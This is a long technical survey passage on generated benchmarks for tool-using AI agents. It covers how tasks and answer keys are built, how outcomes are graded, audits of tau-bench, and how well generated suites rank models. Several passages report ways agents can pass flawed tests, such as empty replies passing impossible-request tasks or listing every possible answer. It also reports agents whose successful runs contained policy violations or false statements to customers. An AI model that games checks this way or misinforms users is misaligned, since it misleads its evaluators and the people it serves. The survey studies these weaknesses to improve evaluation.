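| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic validator, on 959 draft tasks from the largest run | 74% accepted |
| Audit by the researchers of 100 finished tasks | 95 valid as written |
| Annotators' review of the 750 tasks used to test models | 99% of questions valid |

The validator rejected some tasks because the request didn't match the required effects. The annotators' 99% may partly reflect an easier standard, since a question can be sensible without mentioning everything the task requires. For 104 of the same 750 tasks, even the recorded trace didn't produce all the required effects, though that is a fault of grading rather than wording.

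One of the benchmark's 15 categories consists of deliberately vague requests that several tools could satisfy. An assistant might sensibly ask the user what they meant, but Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge that a model can fail a task for doing so. They suggest refining the request before turning the trace into a task.

### Rebuilding the program from the request

A more direct check is a round trip. A second model writes a program from only the request and the documentation, and the generator compares it with the original. Crouse and colleagues do this for their training data, requiring only that the new sequence of calls contain all the "leaves" of the original. These appear to be the argument values that don't come from another call, such as the title of the film. If the new sequence passes, it replaces the original, so the recorded answer is one that a model derived from the request.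 The check can still miss an ambiguity, because a sequence that booked the second showing would contain the same title and pass.

Crouse and colleagues trained one model on 2,000 examples made with the round trip and another on 2,000 made without it. The first scored 28.5% on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, and the second scored 25.4%. A language-model judge had filtered both sets, so the round trip probably caught faults that the judge missed. However, the difference is small, and it measures how useful the data are for training rather than how many requests were faulty.

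*ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) first chooses only the names of the functions. A language model then writes a request that should imply exactly those calls, and derives the arguments from that request. This makes the answer less likely to depend on a value missing from the request. However, the calls must be independent of each other, which excludes the chains that StateGen was built to produce.

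When a check fails, Zeng and colleagues have the model revise its output up to three times before discarding the example. They warn that discarding failures outright can favour short or overly explicit requests. The same could happen to a benchmark, because an instruction is most likely to pass a round-trip check if it spells out the program.

Research outside tool use shows what a round trip can and can't detect. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses the loss of information to create altered versions of a function for testing. A language model describes the function's general purpose, and code written from that description serves as the altered version. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) warns that two translations of a text into formal logic can agree with each other and still both misrepresent the text. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a comparison on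 mathematical statements in which a round trip had an F1 score of 0.65 and the competing method 0.85.

A tool-use generator has an advantage because it can run both programs from the same starting state and compare the outcomes. But this makes the round trip almost the same as the test. If the second model fails, the instruction may be unclear, or the model may not be good enough.

Repeated attempts can help tell these apart. *LHAW* (2026) describes a method that removes details from clear tasks and has an agent attempt each altered task several times. If every attempt fails but all end in the same state, the method classifies the altered task as a new task rather than an underspecified one. The same reasoning could apply to generated instructions. If several strong models independently reach the same unexpected outcome, the instruction probably describes a different program from the reference.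 If they end in different states, it is probably ambiguous or too hard. StateEval already has the starting states and recorded outcomes needed for this, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4.1, so their failures would be better evidence of faulty wording.

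## How is a model's answer checked when many programs are correct?

Even a clear instruction usually has several correct solutions. A request to delete one session and store another doesn't specify the order of the two calls, and a model may first read a record to confirm it is the right one. A test that compares the model's program with the reference program, as text or as a list of calls, would reject these correct alternatives.

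Comparing final answers as text causes similar problems. If the expected answer is "$52.49", an exact match rejects "52.49 dollars". A more lenient test looks for the expected text anywhere in the reply, but then "the ticket isn't refundable" passes when the expected answer is "refundable". Zhu, Jin and colleagues also warn in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that a model can pass such a test by listing every possible answer.

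StateGen instead runs the model's program and compares the outcome with the one it recorded from the reference program.

### Recording the right outcome

Besides possible mismatches between the state machine and the real API, Huang and colleagues had another reason for not using the predicted final state as the oracle. Some of its values remain abstract, such as the identifier that a remote database will give a new record. What StateGen records instead depends on the API:

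| API | What runs | What StateGen compares |
|---|---|---|
| Session Service | The real service, installed locally | All records in the database |
| PyTorch | The library itself | Shapes and values of the resulting tensors |
| ElevenLabs | A mock, a local program that stands in for the remote service | The state changes that the mock records |

In the session service, the server may also give the same record a different identifier on every run, so the comparison has to ignore such fields or work out which records correspond. Running the reference program twice would show which fields vary.

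For tensors, StateGen fixes the starting values so that the same computation always gives the same result. Comparing values as well as shapes matters because swapping the rows and columns of a 32 × 32 image, for example, changes its contents but not its shape. The comparison also needs a small tolerance because two correct programs may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different rounding errors.

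Wrong programs can also pass when the test inputs vary too little. KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU code, varied the numbers in its test tensors but not their shapes or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues found that this led KernelBench to overestimate the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. A StateEval program that works for only one shape could also pass, although this matters less when the instruction specifies the shape.

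The ElevenLabs mock answers each call and records how the call changes the state. It can record which voice a call used, which is easier to compare than two audio recordings of the same sentence. The tools accept many wrong arguments, so the final comparison is especially important here. Depending on the model, 52–83% of the failed ElevenLabs programs ran to the end without an error, and only the comparison showed that they were wrong.

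### Four programs and three ways to judge them

Suppose a server holds two sessions, "cohort A" and "cohort B", and the instruction is to delete A and store a new session called "cohort C". The table shows the results of judging four possible programs in three ways. The comparison of final states ignores identifiers.

| Program | Trace-based: same calls in the same order | Final-state: same records at the end | Effect-based: A deleted, C created, B never deleted |
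|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A, create C (reference) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Create C, delete A | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Delete A, create C, read C | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Delete A, delete B, create B, create C | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The first three programs are all correct, but an exact comparison of calls accepts only the reference. The fourth program deletes B and then creates a copy. The final records look right, but the copy has a new identifier, so any saved link to the original is broken. Comparing the identifiers of records that existed beforehand would reveal this, but not whether a program had read somebody's confidential session, because reading changes nothing in the database.

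Final-state judging is a good choice when the request concerns only what exists at the end, and when the recorded state includes everything the calls could damage. It gives models the most freedom in how they solve the task.

When the steps themselves matter, the test has to examine the trace. For example, an assistant may have to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund, or avoid calling the wrong person. MANTRA's checks show that the trace doesn't have to match a reference exactly.

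Effect-based judging is useful when a task can be done in several correct ways but some intermediate results are essential. It is also the natural choice for tasks in which the model mostly looks things up, where the final state is the same whether or not the model did anything.

### Violations behind a correct final state

τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one and may also require the assistant to tell the customer certain facts. Its successor, τ²-bench, still works this way, as *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes.

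In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how many violations such a test overlooks. They ran three models on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks and had GPT-5 review the conversations for six kinds of violation, such as breaking a policy or inventing a price. Of the runs that τ-bench counted as successes, between about 27% (for GPT-5) and 78% (for Mistral Large 3 on airline tasks) contained at least one violation. On the shop tasks, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi K2 Thinking (68% versus 61%). When only runs without violations counted, Mistral's rate fell to 16% and Kimi's to 27%.

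Cao and colleagues read all 131 flagged airline successes and confirmed about 94% of them. They didn't do the same for the successes GPT-5 had cleared, so it isn't clear how many violations the model missed.

Actions that broke a policy made up only 24–35% of the airline violations, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements, such as a wrong explanation of the refund rules. A list of calls wouldn't reveal these either, so a test meant to catch them has to check the assistant's messages.

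A few successes were accidental. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, and the assistant passed only because it had no chance to make the call.

The choice of oracle can also affect conclusions about what models do wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of calls in models' attempts with the number in a successful reference. On airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing call was associated with 87–96% lower odds of success, and each extra or missing read with only 4–19% lower odds. The paper concludes that failures come mainly from state-changing calls. But τ-bench compares the final database, which an extra read can't change, so part of this difference follows from how the benchmark defines success.

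### Scoring effects instead of calls

DynamicMCPBench, by Kamiński and colleagues, judges a model by the effects that each task lists. Ordinary code applies four kinds of check:

- A tool check requires a call to any one of a set of equivalent tools, if necessary with certain arguments.
- A value check requires certain text to appear in a tool's output or in the final message.
- A "minefield" is a forbidden effect, such as deleting the wrong file. Any such effect fails the task.
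- An ordering rule applies only where one effect really depends on another.

In the task that compares Apple, Microsoft and Google, the recorded run fetched a year of share prices with a tool called `download`. The check for this step also accepts `get_price_history`, because both tools return the same information. Another check requires the final message to contain "Google" and "balance sheet", among other words. Kamiński and colleagues say they never grade the final answer, but this check would fail a good comparison that used the name Alphabet instead of Google.

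Only 15.5% of the tool checks list more than one tool. Kamiński and colleagues examined 67 of the listed alternatives and found that all were equivalent, but they didn't measure how many equivalent tools the lists omit.

Live data also make answers hard to check because the same call can return different results at different times. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated the calls from 246 recorded runs, only 33% of the completed calls returned the same result. Almost all the others still worked but returned something different. To compare models fairly, the benchmark replays recorded results instead of contacting the live servers.

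Replay limits how a model can solve a task, because a call returns an error unless it is close enough to one in the recording. In the share-price example, the recorded run used only `download`, so a model that called `get_price_history` would apparently get an error during replay, even though the check accepts that tool. The model could use that tool only on the live servers.

Annotators compared the automatic verdicts with their own for one of the stronger models. They made 975 judgments covering all 750 tasks:

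| Automatic verdict | Annotator would pass | Annotator would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (514) | 488 | 26 |
| Fail (461) | 230 | 231 |

A pass was therefore usually right, but an annotator would have accepted half of the failures. By the annotators' standard, the model passed 74% of the time instead of 53%. Kamiński and colleagues accept this strictness and describe their scores as lower bounds. But they checked only one model, so the scoring could be stricter for some models than others and change how the models rank.

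Unlisted equivalent tools may explain only a small part of the disagreement. Four language models reviewed 4,500 failed tool checks, and each found an equivalent effect in only about 5–6% of them. But the annotators judged whole attempts rather than single checks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### An answer key that nobody ran

Some APIs can't be run for a test, perhaps because they are private or have no safe test environment. Agent Seer, the system by Karumuri and colleagues, works from the specification alone:

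1. A language model describes each tool's purpose, required parameters and typical use.
2. It writes a request and an ordered list of the expected calls, including their arguments.
3. It invents an output for each call.
4. It splits some of the longer tasks into conversations, whose later turns refer to values in the invented outputs.

A separate test program can then give a model the request, return the invented outputs in response to its calls, and compare those calls with the expected ones.

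Karumuri and colleagues generated 337 scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash judge their quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scenarios averaged 0.911 for correct tool calls and 0.855 for coherence. A second judge, a Qwen3.5 model, gave almost the same average for tool calls, and its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.79. For coherence, the correlation was only 0.42, and the second judge's average was about 0.16 lower. The closer agreement on tool calls is still limited evidence that the calls are correct, because neither judge ran the tools and both could make the same mistake.

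The arguments were the weakest part of the expected calls, receiving a perfect score in only 42% of the judged records. A wrong value was the main problem in 223 of the faulty records, and the next most common problem accounted for 44. Wrong values are serious in an answer key because a model that supplies the right value fails.

Running the calls would catch some of these errors, but not all. Three Git scenarios expected commands such as `fetch` and `revert`, which exist in Git but not in the specification's tools, so calling them would have failed. Some Redis database scenarios left out an expiry time that the request implied. Those calls would have run without an error and stored the data for too long.

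Karumuri and colleagues also acknowledge that identifiers may not match between calls, because the language model invents each output independently. For example, the invented output of `create_session` might contain `s-101`, while the expected next call uses `s-204`. A model that correctly passed on `s-101` would then fail. They suggest keeping a shared record of state throughout the workflow, which is roughly what StateGen's state schema does.

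### What audits of existing benchmarks found

Zhu and colleagues audited ten widely used benchmarks of AI agents. Seven had flaws in their tasks, and seven had flaws in how they judged the outcome.

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the expected outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks and scores 38% overall, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

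Tests built from generated programs can have the same weakness if they compare only the database. In the simplified session service, the server starts empty, and 6 of the 51 valid five-call sequences leave it empty. Each of the six contains at least one read, so StateGen's `RESULT` variable helps.

Faults in the environment can also make scores too low. In the web-browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, 13 of 46 tasks stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. A local copy of a service, like the one StateGen uses for sessions, avoids this problem.

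Zhu and colleagues recommend three safeguards for comparing states:

- The answer key should include every state that a correct solution could produce. StateGen records one outcome for each run, so it can wrongly fail a model when the instruction leaves a choice open.
- The comparison should include things that the task shouldn't change. StateGen does this for the session service by recording every item in the database.
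- The expected state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change won't produce it.

Even a well-designed comparison fails if the expected state is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and shop task in τ-bench and found that errors in the expected answers capped the score at about 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

In one shop task, the expected solution exchanged a product for the identical product, although the shop's policy requires a different option. In one airline task, the expected solution gave a customer $150 for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. In addition, 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions were incomplete. Under one instruction, the customer had to pay with "the credit card", but there were two cards on file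 and the answer key accepted only one.

Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers and instructions and called the result τ-Bench Verified. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

| Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 45.3% | 51.3% | 49.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 78.9% | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| Shop, original | 77.1% | 73.3% | 64.3% |
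| Shop, corrected | 81.4% | 82.3% | 66.9% |

On the airline tasks, GPT-5 moved from last place to first, so the errors had hidden differences between the models as well as lowering their scores. The corrections changed both the instructions and the answers, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

*Benchmark*, a page about the original airline set on Princeton's agent leaderboard HAL, also reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. HAL uses only the other 26 for its main results. τ-bench's own maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

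### Errors that running the program can't reveal

Running the reference program might not have exposed the mistake in the shop task. If the shop's software accepts an exchange for the identical product, the program succeeds and the forbidden exchange becomes part of the expected outcome.

A bug in the API or the mock can enter the answer key in the same way. Suppose a faulty session service deletes every session that has the same title as the one requested. The server holds two sessions, both called "cohort A", and the task is to delete the older one. The reference program makes the correct call, the service deletes both sessions, and StateGen records an empty server as the right outcome.

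A model that makes the same call on the same faulty service also passes, so the bug may go unnoticed. But a more careful model might check the result, find that the newer session is missing, and restore it. That model would fail the test even though it left the service in the state the user wanted.

The state machine's prediction isn't good enough to serve as the oracle, but it could help here. It would predict that one session remains, and the mismatch with the recorded outcome would alert the developers. This works best when the state machine and the service were developed independently, as they were for the session service and PyTorch. For ElevenLabs, Huang and colleagues supplied both the state machine and the mock. If they misunderstood how the real service chooses a voice, the prediction and the recorded outcome could be wrong in the same way.

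## What have generated suites shown about models, and do the results carry over to real use?

In mid-2025, Huang and colleagues ran five language models on StateEval. The best, GPT-4.1, solved 56% of the 120 tasks on the first attempt. Nobody seems to have published a later run, so the results only cover models that are now far behind newer ones.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved. Huang and colleagues state only some of the rates for single APIs, but the others follow from the overall scores and the breakdown of errors.

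| Model | Session Service (40 tasks) | PyTorch (40 tasks) | ElevenLabs (40 tasks) | All 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 31 | 22 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 28 | 16 | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9 | 22 | 11 | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 13 | 18 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 9 | 12 | 9 | 25% |

The suite is too small to separate models of similar ability. A score of 56% on its 120 tasks has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, and the margin for scores on one API's tasks is about 15 points. GPT-4.1-nano beat Llama 4 Scout by one task.

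GPT-4.1 solved more than twice as many PyTorch tasks as session tasks. Huang and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains this, since the internet has many PyTorch examples and few for this session service. But the APIs differ in other ways, such as where they store state. Renaming the PyTorch functions, updating the documentation to match and rerunning the tasks would show how much familiarity matters.

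The five models scored nearly the same on the session tasks, although they differed widely on PyTorch. The session tasks may have been too hard for all five. Faulty tasks could also have held every score down, for example if an instruction was underspecified or the comparison of database records was too strict.

Stronger models crashed less often, so a larger share of their failures were wrong results, caught only in the final comparison. In the PyTorch tasks, 27 of Qwen2.5-Coder's 28 failures were crashes and one was a wrong result, while GPT-4.1 crashed three times and produced a wrong result six times. Python syntax errors accounted for 11 of Qwen2.5-Coder's 31 failures on ElevenLabs.

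### How StateEval compares with other benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also measured how much the calls in StateEval's reference programs depend on each other. The longest chain in the table is the number of successive links in which one call's output becomes another's input.

| Benchmark | Calls per task | Longest chain | Variables shared between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
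| DS-1000 (data science questions from Stack Overflow) | 2.07 | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| BigCodeBench | 3.68 | 0.48 | 1.07 |
| Berkeley leaderboard (two subsets) | 2.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| StateEval | 7.16 | 2.00 | 5.03 |

StateEval has much more data flow than the other benchmarks, but its chains are still short, averaging two links when a path of five calls could contain a chain of four. Huang and colleagues also didn't vary the dependence between calls while keeping the rest of the task the same, so the figures don't show how much it adds to the difficulty.

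### Invented functions on a hidden graph

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, built FuncBenchGen to control exactly this. Its functions have no meaning and no connection to a real service. Here is a small example in its style:

```
func_yep(a)      returns b
func_rol(b)      returns c
func_tam(b, c)   returns t    # the target
func_kiv(b)      returns d    # not needed
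```

The model under test knows the value of `a` and has to find the value of `t`. FuncBenchGen creates such a task as follows:

1. It builds a chain of functions that leads to the target. The number of links in this chain is the task's depth.
2. It adds more required functions, whose outputs feed into existing ones, without making the longest chain any longer.
3. It adds distractors, functions that the solution doesn't need. A connected distractor, like `func_kiv`, accepts a value from a required function. A disconnected one has no link to the solution.
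4. It gives each function a random name and each variable a type, a subtype and a random three-digit value.

The model receives the functions' descriptions but not the graph. It has to infer the links from the types and subtypes, since an output fits an input only if both match. It can make several calls at a time and reads the results before continuing.

A function returns the right value only if all its inputs are right. Otherwise it returns a random number and no error message, so one mistake can spread unnoticed through the rest of the task.

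### Longer and deeper tasks

The table shows the success rates of the seven models that Maekawa and colleagues tested, averaged over depths and distractors. The percentages are consistent with 200, 450 and 500 attempts per model for the three sizes.

| Model | 5 required calls | 10 required calls | 20 required calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
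| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Much of GPT-5's decline would occur even if the model were equally reliable on every call. A model that completes ten calls 38.2% of the time would complete two sets of ten in a row 14.6% of the time, which is almost exactly GPT-5's rate for 20 calls. Between five and ten calls, the rate fell faster than it would with constant reliability, so the longer tasks were probably also somewhat harder per call.

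On tasks requiring ten calls, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% at depth 1, where nine functions feed directly into the target, but fewer than 30% at depths of 4 to 8. Its success rate rose slightly when the functions formed a single chain or nearly so, perhaps because there were fewer choices at each step. The number of calls in a benchmark's tasks is therefore a poor guide to their difficulty unless one also knows how the calls depend on each other.

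Connected distractors lowered most models' scores more than disconnected ones did. GPT-5 did better with disconnected distractors than with none, which Maekawa and colleagues think may be because the extra functions prompted it to consider its calls more carefully. GPT-5's scores also depended on its reasoning effort. At the minimum setting, it solved more than half of the five-call tasks without distractors but fewer than 20% with them.

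### Reminding the model of what it knows

GPT-5 never called a function that didn't exist or supplied the wrong number of inputs. In about 80% of its faulty calls, it used a variable whose value it hadn't yet obtained. In the other 20%, it had obtained the value but passed a different one.

Maekawa and colleagues therefore changed the functions so that each reply also listed all the values the model had already obtained, including any wrong ones. GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, although the list contained no new information. These percentages fit 50 and 65 successes in 80 attempts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The list barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, or made them slightly worse. The experiment covered only tasks with five required calls and connected distractors.

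A developer could add such a reminder to real tools with a simple wrapper, but it may help less there because real names carry meaning. For a person or a model, it is easier to connect a `hotel_id` with the hotel search that returned it than a three-digit number with `func_yep`.

### Two generated suites that disagree

StateEval and FuncBenchGen both tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but ranked them in opposite order. On StateEval, GPT-4.1 scored 56% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45%. On FuncBenchGen's tasks with five required calls, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31.5% and GPT-4.1 12.0%. Only the StateEval gap is small enough to be partly due to chance.

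The two suites probably test different skills. StateEval's instructions mostly spell out the steps. FuncBenchGen gives only the target, so the model has to work out the steps, which should favour a reasoning model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Although both suites generate tests of five dependent calls, they rank these two models in opposite order.

### Results from 2026

More recent models do much better on some generated tasks with dependent calls. *APIFlow-Bench* reports about 44,000 attempts by 19 models, covering single subtasks and long chains of them. The models passed about 85% overall. The pass rate depended on the skill that the task mainly required:

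| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Carrying state across calls | 91.2% |
| Repairing a rejected request | 88.9% |
| Confirming that a change took effect | 88.4% |
| Reading a list to its last page | 87.8% |
| Waiting and retrying after an error | 84.6% |
| Renewing an expired access token | 80.7% |
| Choosing among similar-looking calls | 76.1% |

Passing values from call to call was the easiest skill here, though it was the main difficulty in FuncBenchGen. The hardest was choosing the right call among similar ones, which resembles the problem of connected distractors. The tasks are too different to show how much of the improvement comes from better models.

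Keeping track of state without help remains difficult. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how a service will respond after a specified change, without calling it. Four current models predicted 54.3–61.7% of the affected steps correctly when given the correct earlier responses, but only 23.2–33.2% without them. When they had to continue from their own predictions, the first error typically came within three calls. Supplying the correct responses is only loosely comparable to the reminders in FuncBenchGen, which repeated what the model had already seen. An agent that calls a real service sees the real responses, so it rarely has to predict many steps ahead.

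### Why scores fell on TASTE's tasks

Keren and colleagues compared agents' scores on the corrected τ²-bench with their scores on TASTE's more varied tasks. In this table, Gemini 3 Flash simulates the customer, and each cell gives the τ²-bench score followed by the TASTE score.

| Agent | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
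| DeepSeek 3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
| Qwen-32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |

Keren and colleagues conclude that high scores on the older benchmark often reflect saturation more than robust ability. But scores also fell because they deliberately made the tasks harder. In one airline task, the customer insists on paying with a card that isn't in the profile, claims a higher membership level than he has, and demands $150 in compensation instead of $50. An agent that gives in has failed to resist pressure, which has little to do with handling an unusual combination of tools.

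Two agents were also tested in the airline and shop domains before and after the hardening. Their success rates were 36–55% lower after Gemini 3 hardened the tasks, as it did for the final benchmark, and 16–37% lower after GPT-5.2 did. In these domains, Gemini 3 Flash scored 50–53% lower on the final benchmark than on the older one, so hardening could explain most or all of that drop.

A smaller experiment with AppWorld, where agents write code that uses simulated apps, separates the two effects more clearly:

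| Agent | Original tasks | Generated tasks | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.2% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84.0% | 54.0% |

Before hardening, the generated tasks were about as easy as the original ones or easier, so the new call sequences didn't lower the scores. The original set had only 24 tasks and the generated set had 50, and each agent attempted each task once, but DeepSeek 3.1's jump from 42% to 84% is still too large to be chance. All four agents scored almost the same on the generated tasks, which hid a difference between them.

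Longer sequences seem to make the customer-service tasks harder. Across the three domains, agents scored 13–20 percentage points lower on long tasks than on short ones. In the airline and shop domains, they scored 16–31 points lower when a large share of the calls changed data. Long tasks may differ from short ones in other ways, but length is a more plausible cause of the remaining drop than variety.

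### Do generated and hand-written suites rank models alike?

A generated suite could be easier or harder than real work and still be useful, as long as better models score higher. Keren and colleagues don't report how well the agents' rankings on the older and new tasks agree, but one can calculate this from their scores. Five agents took every test with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer and again with GPT-5.2. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the older-task and new-task rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

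| Simulated customer | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

With only five agents, a few close scores can change these numbers a lot. Still, agreement ranged from almost perfect to none, depending on the domain and which model played the customer. The hardening may also have changed the rankings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of generating the tasks.

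*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the question most directly. It proposes measures of how well synthetic tool-use data can replace real data. These include the average difference between agents' success rates on the two sets and the correlation between the agents' rankings. Wang and colleagues used three existing benchmarks as the real data and made synthetic versions by, for example, masking words in the instructions and having a language model fill the gaps. On a set of requests for sightseeing recommendations, the agents' ranking by tool calls stayed largely the same even when heavy masking changed which tools the tasks required.

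This is weak evidence because Wang and colleagues ranked only three small models, with about 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would be identical one time in six. Models of such different sizes are also easy to rank. The reference answers for the masked tasks came from Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of the three, which probably gave it an advantage.

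Research on question answering suggests that generated tests may not rank language models the way human-written tests do. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) studied systems that retrieve passages from documents and have a language model write the answer. For each of four document collections, they compared about 100 human questions with 100 written by GPT-4o. When they changed how many passages a system retrieved, both sets of questions ranked the versions similarly. When they changed the language model, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed.

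The human questions were often vague, while GPT-4o's were more specific and easier to answer from a single passage. van Elburg and colleagues suggest that this mismatch, and perhaps a bias towards certain models' writing styles, caused the disagreement. They compared only four or five systems at a time, so the correlations are rough. But the comparison that failed was between language models, which is what tool-use benchmarks are usually for.

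Results for science agents are more encouraging. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) compares 37 expert-curated tasks with 47 that a pipeline generated from research papers and an expert then reviewed. The Claude models ranked in the same order on both sets. The average score was higher on the generated tasks (3.07 points, compared with 1.88), probably because they were narrower and required fewer judgments about the subject.

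A suite can also rank models consistently while measuring the wrong thing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) repeatedly drew 15 random tasks from each of several agent benchmarks, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all tasks. With 30 tasks per benchmark, the correlation was 0.98. A few dozen tasks from each benchmark can therefore closely reproduce an overall ranking. But if a generator's tasks all reward the same irrelevant skill, adding more of them will make the ranking more stable without correcting it.

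### When one model family plays several parts

In TASTE's conversational benchmark, Gemini models judged the tool sequences and wrote, verified and hardened the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash lost far more of its score than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, even though this use of Gemini models might be expected to favour Gemini agents. Perhaps a Gemini model is good at finding requests that other Gemini models handle badly.

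The choice of model to play the customer affected the ranking more visibly. On the new airline tasks, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 49% to 34% when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash won by 56% to 34%. Each agent did better with a customer from the other company. With 50 tasks, some of this could be luck, but a result that depends on which model plays the customer is weak evidence of how either agent would deal with people.

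TASTE's verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, also biases the suite towards tasks that it can solve itself. This bias will affect results more as the tested models become stronger than the verifier, because the suite will contain few tasks that some of those models can solve and others can't.

Automatic ratings of a benchmark's quality may be biased too. In *AutoSciBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol generated benchmarks for scientific agents. Two model judges both gave these benchmarks higher average scores than human-curated ones in every field. The judges agreed fairly well with each other, but they could still share a bias toward text written by language models. Testing this would require human experts to rate the same benchmarks without knowing who made them.

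### Tasks on real servers

For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,000 tasks for 36 real MCP servers instead of generating them. Each task took an average of 4.6 hours to write, check and document. Generating, hardening and checking a task with TASTE cost about $2.50.

The requests don't name any tools. In one, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on the effectiveness of ad controls, and for the date and location type of the company's advertising campaign with the highest engagement rate. The model has to search a paper archive and then a database in Notion, a note-taking service. It also has to detect that three campaigns tie for the highest rate. The model has access to 15 tools on average and needs about four of them, and almost all tasks require tools from at least two servers.

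A language-model judge passes a task if the final answer covers at least 75% of the facts it should contain. The tool calls don't affect the score. In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored highest of 20 models, passing 82.2% of tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, passing 40.2%. Using a different judge changed a model's score by 2–5 points, so small differences near the top mean little.

Only 36.7% of the failures mainly involved tool calls. The table shows the most common kinds of failure across all models.

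| Main cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopping before collecting all the evidence | 18.7% |
| Misunderstanding the task | 15.1% |
| Combining the results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Not using any tool | 10.5% |
| Failing to recover from an error | 10.3% |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Misreading a tool's response | 7.6% |
| Supplying malformed parameters | 6.9% |

A language model assigned these labels, so they are approximate, but they suggest that StateEval tests only part of what matters. The models it tests write a complete program from detailed instructions, so they can't stop halfway through an investigation, and they don't have to combine search results into an answer. FuncBenchGen can reveal early stopping. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged just over one call in its failed attempts there, whether the task required 5 or 20. MANTRA's assistants also failed mostly by leaving out calls.

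Three models appear in both MCP-Atlas and the TASTE experiments. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. With Gemini 3 Flash as the customer, they were also ahead of it on average on TASTE's new tasks, although it had been ahead of both on the older benchmark. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, however, Gemini 3 Flash stayed ahead of GPT-5.2 on average on the new tasks. The match with MCP-Atlas in the first case may therefore be a coincidence rather than a sign that the generated tasks are a better guide than the older benchmark.

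### Fresh tasks and memorised answers

One of the best arguments for generating tests is that a developer can make new tasks whenever old ones leak into training data. Huang and colleagues point out that their generated programs were unlikely to be in any model's training data. That may no longer hold for the 120 published tasks, but StateGen could produce others from the same state machines. FuncBenchGen also invents the functions at test time, so a model can't have seen the task or the API.

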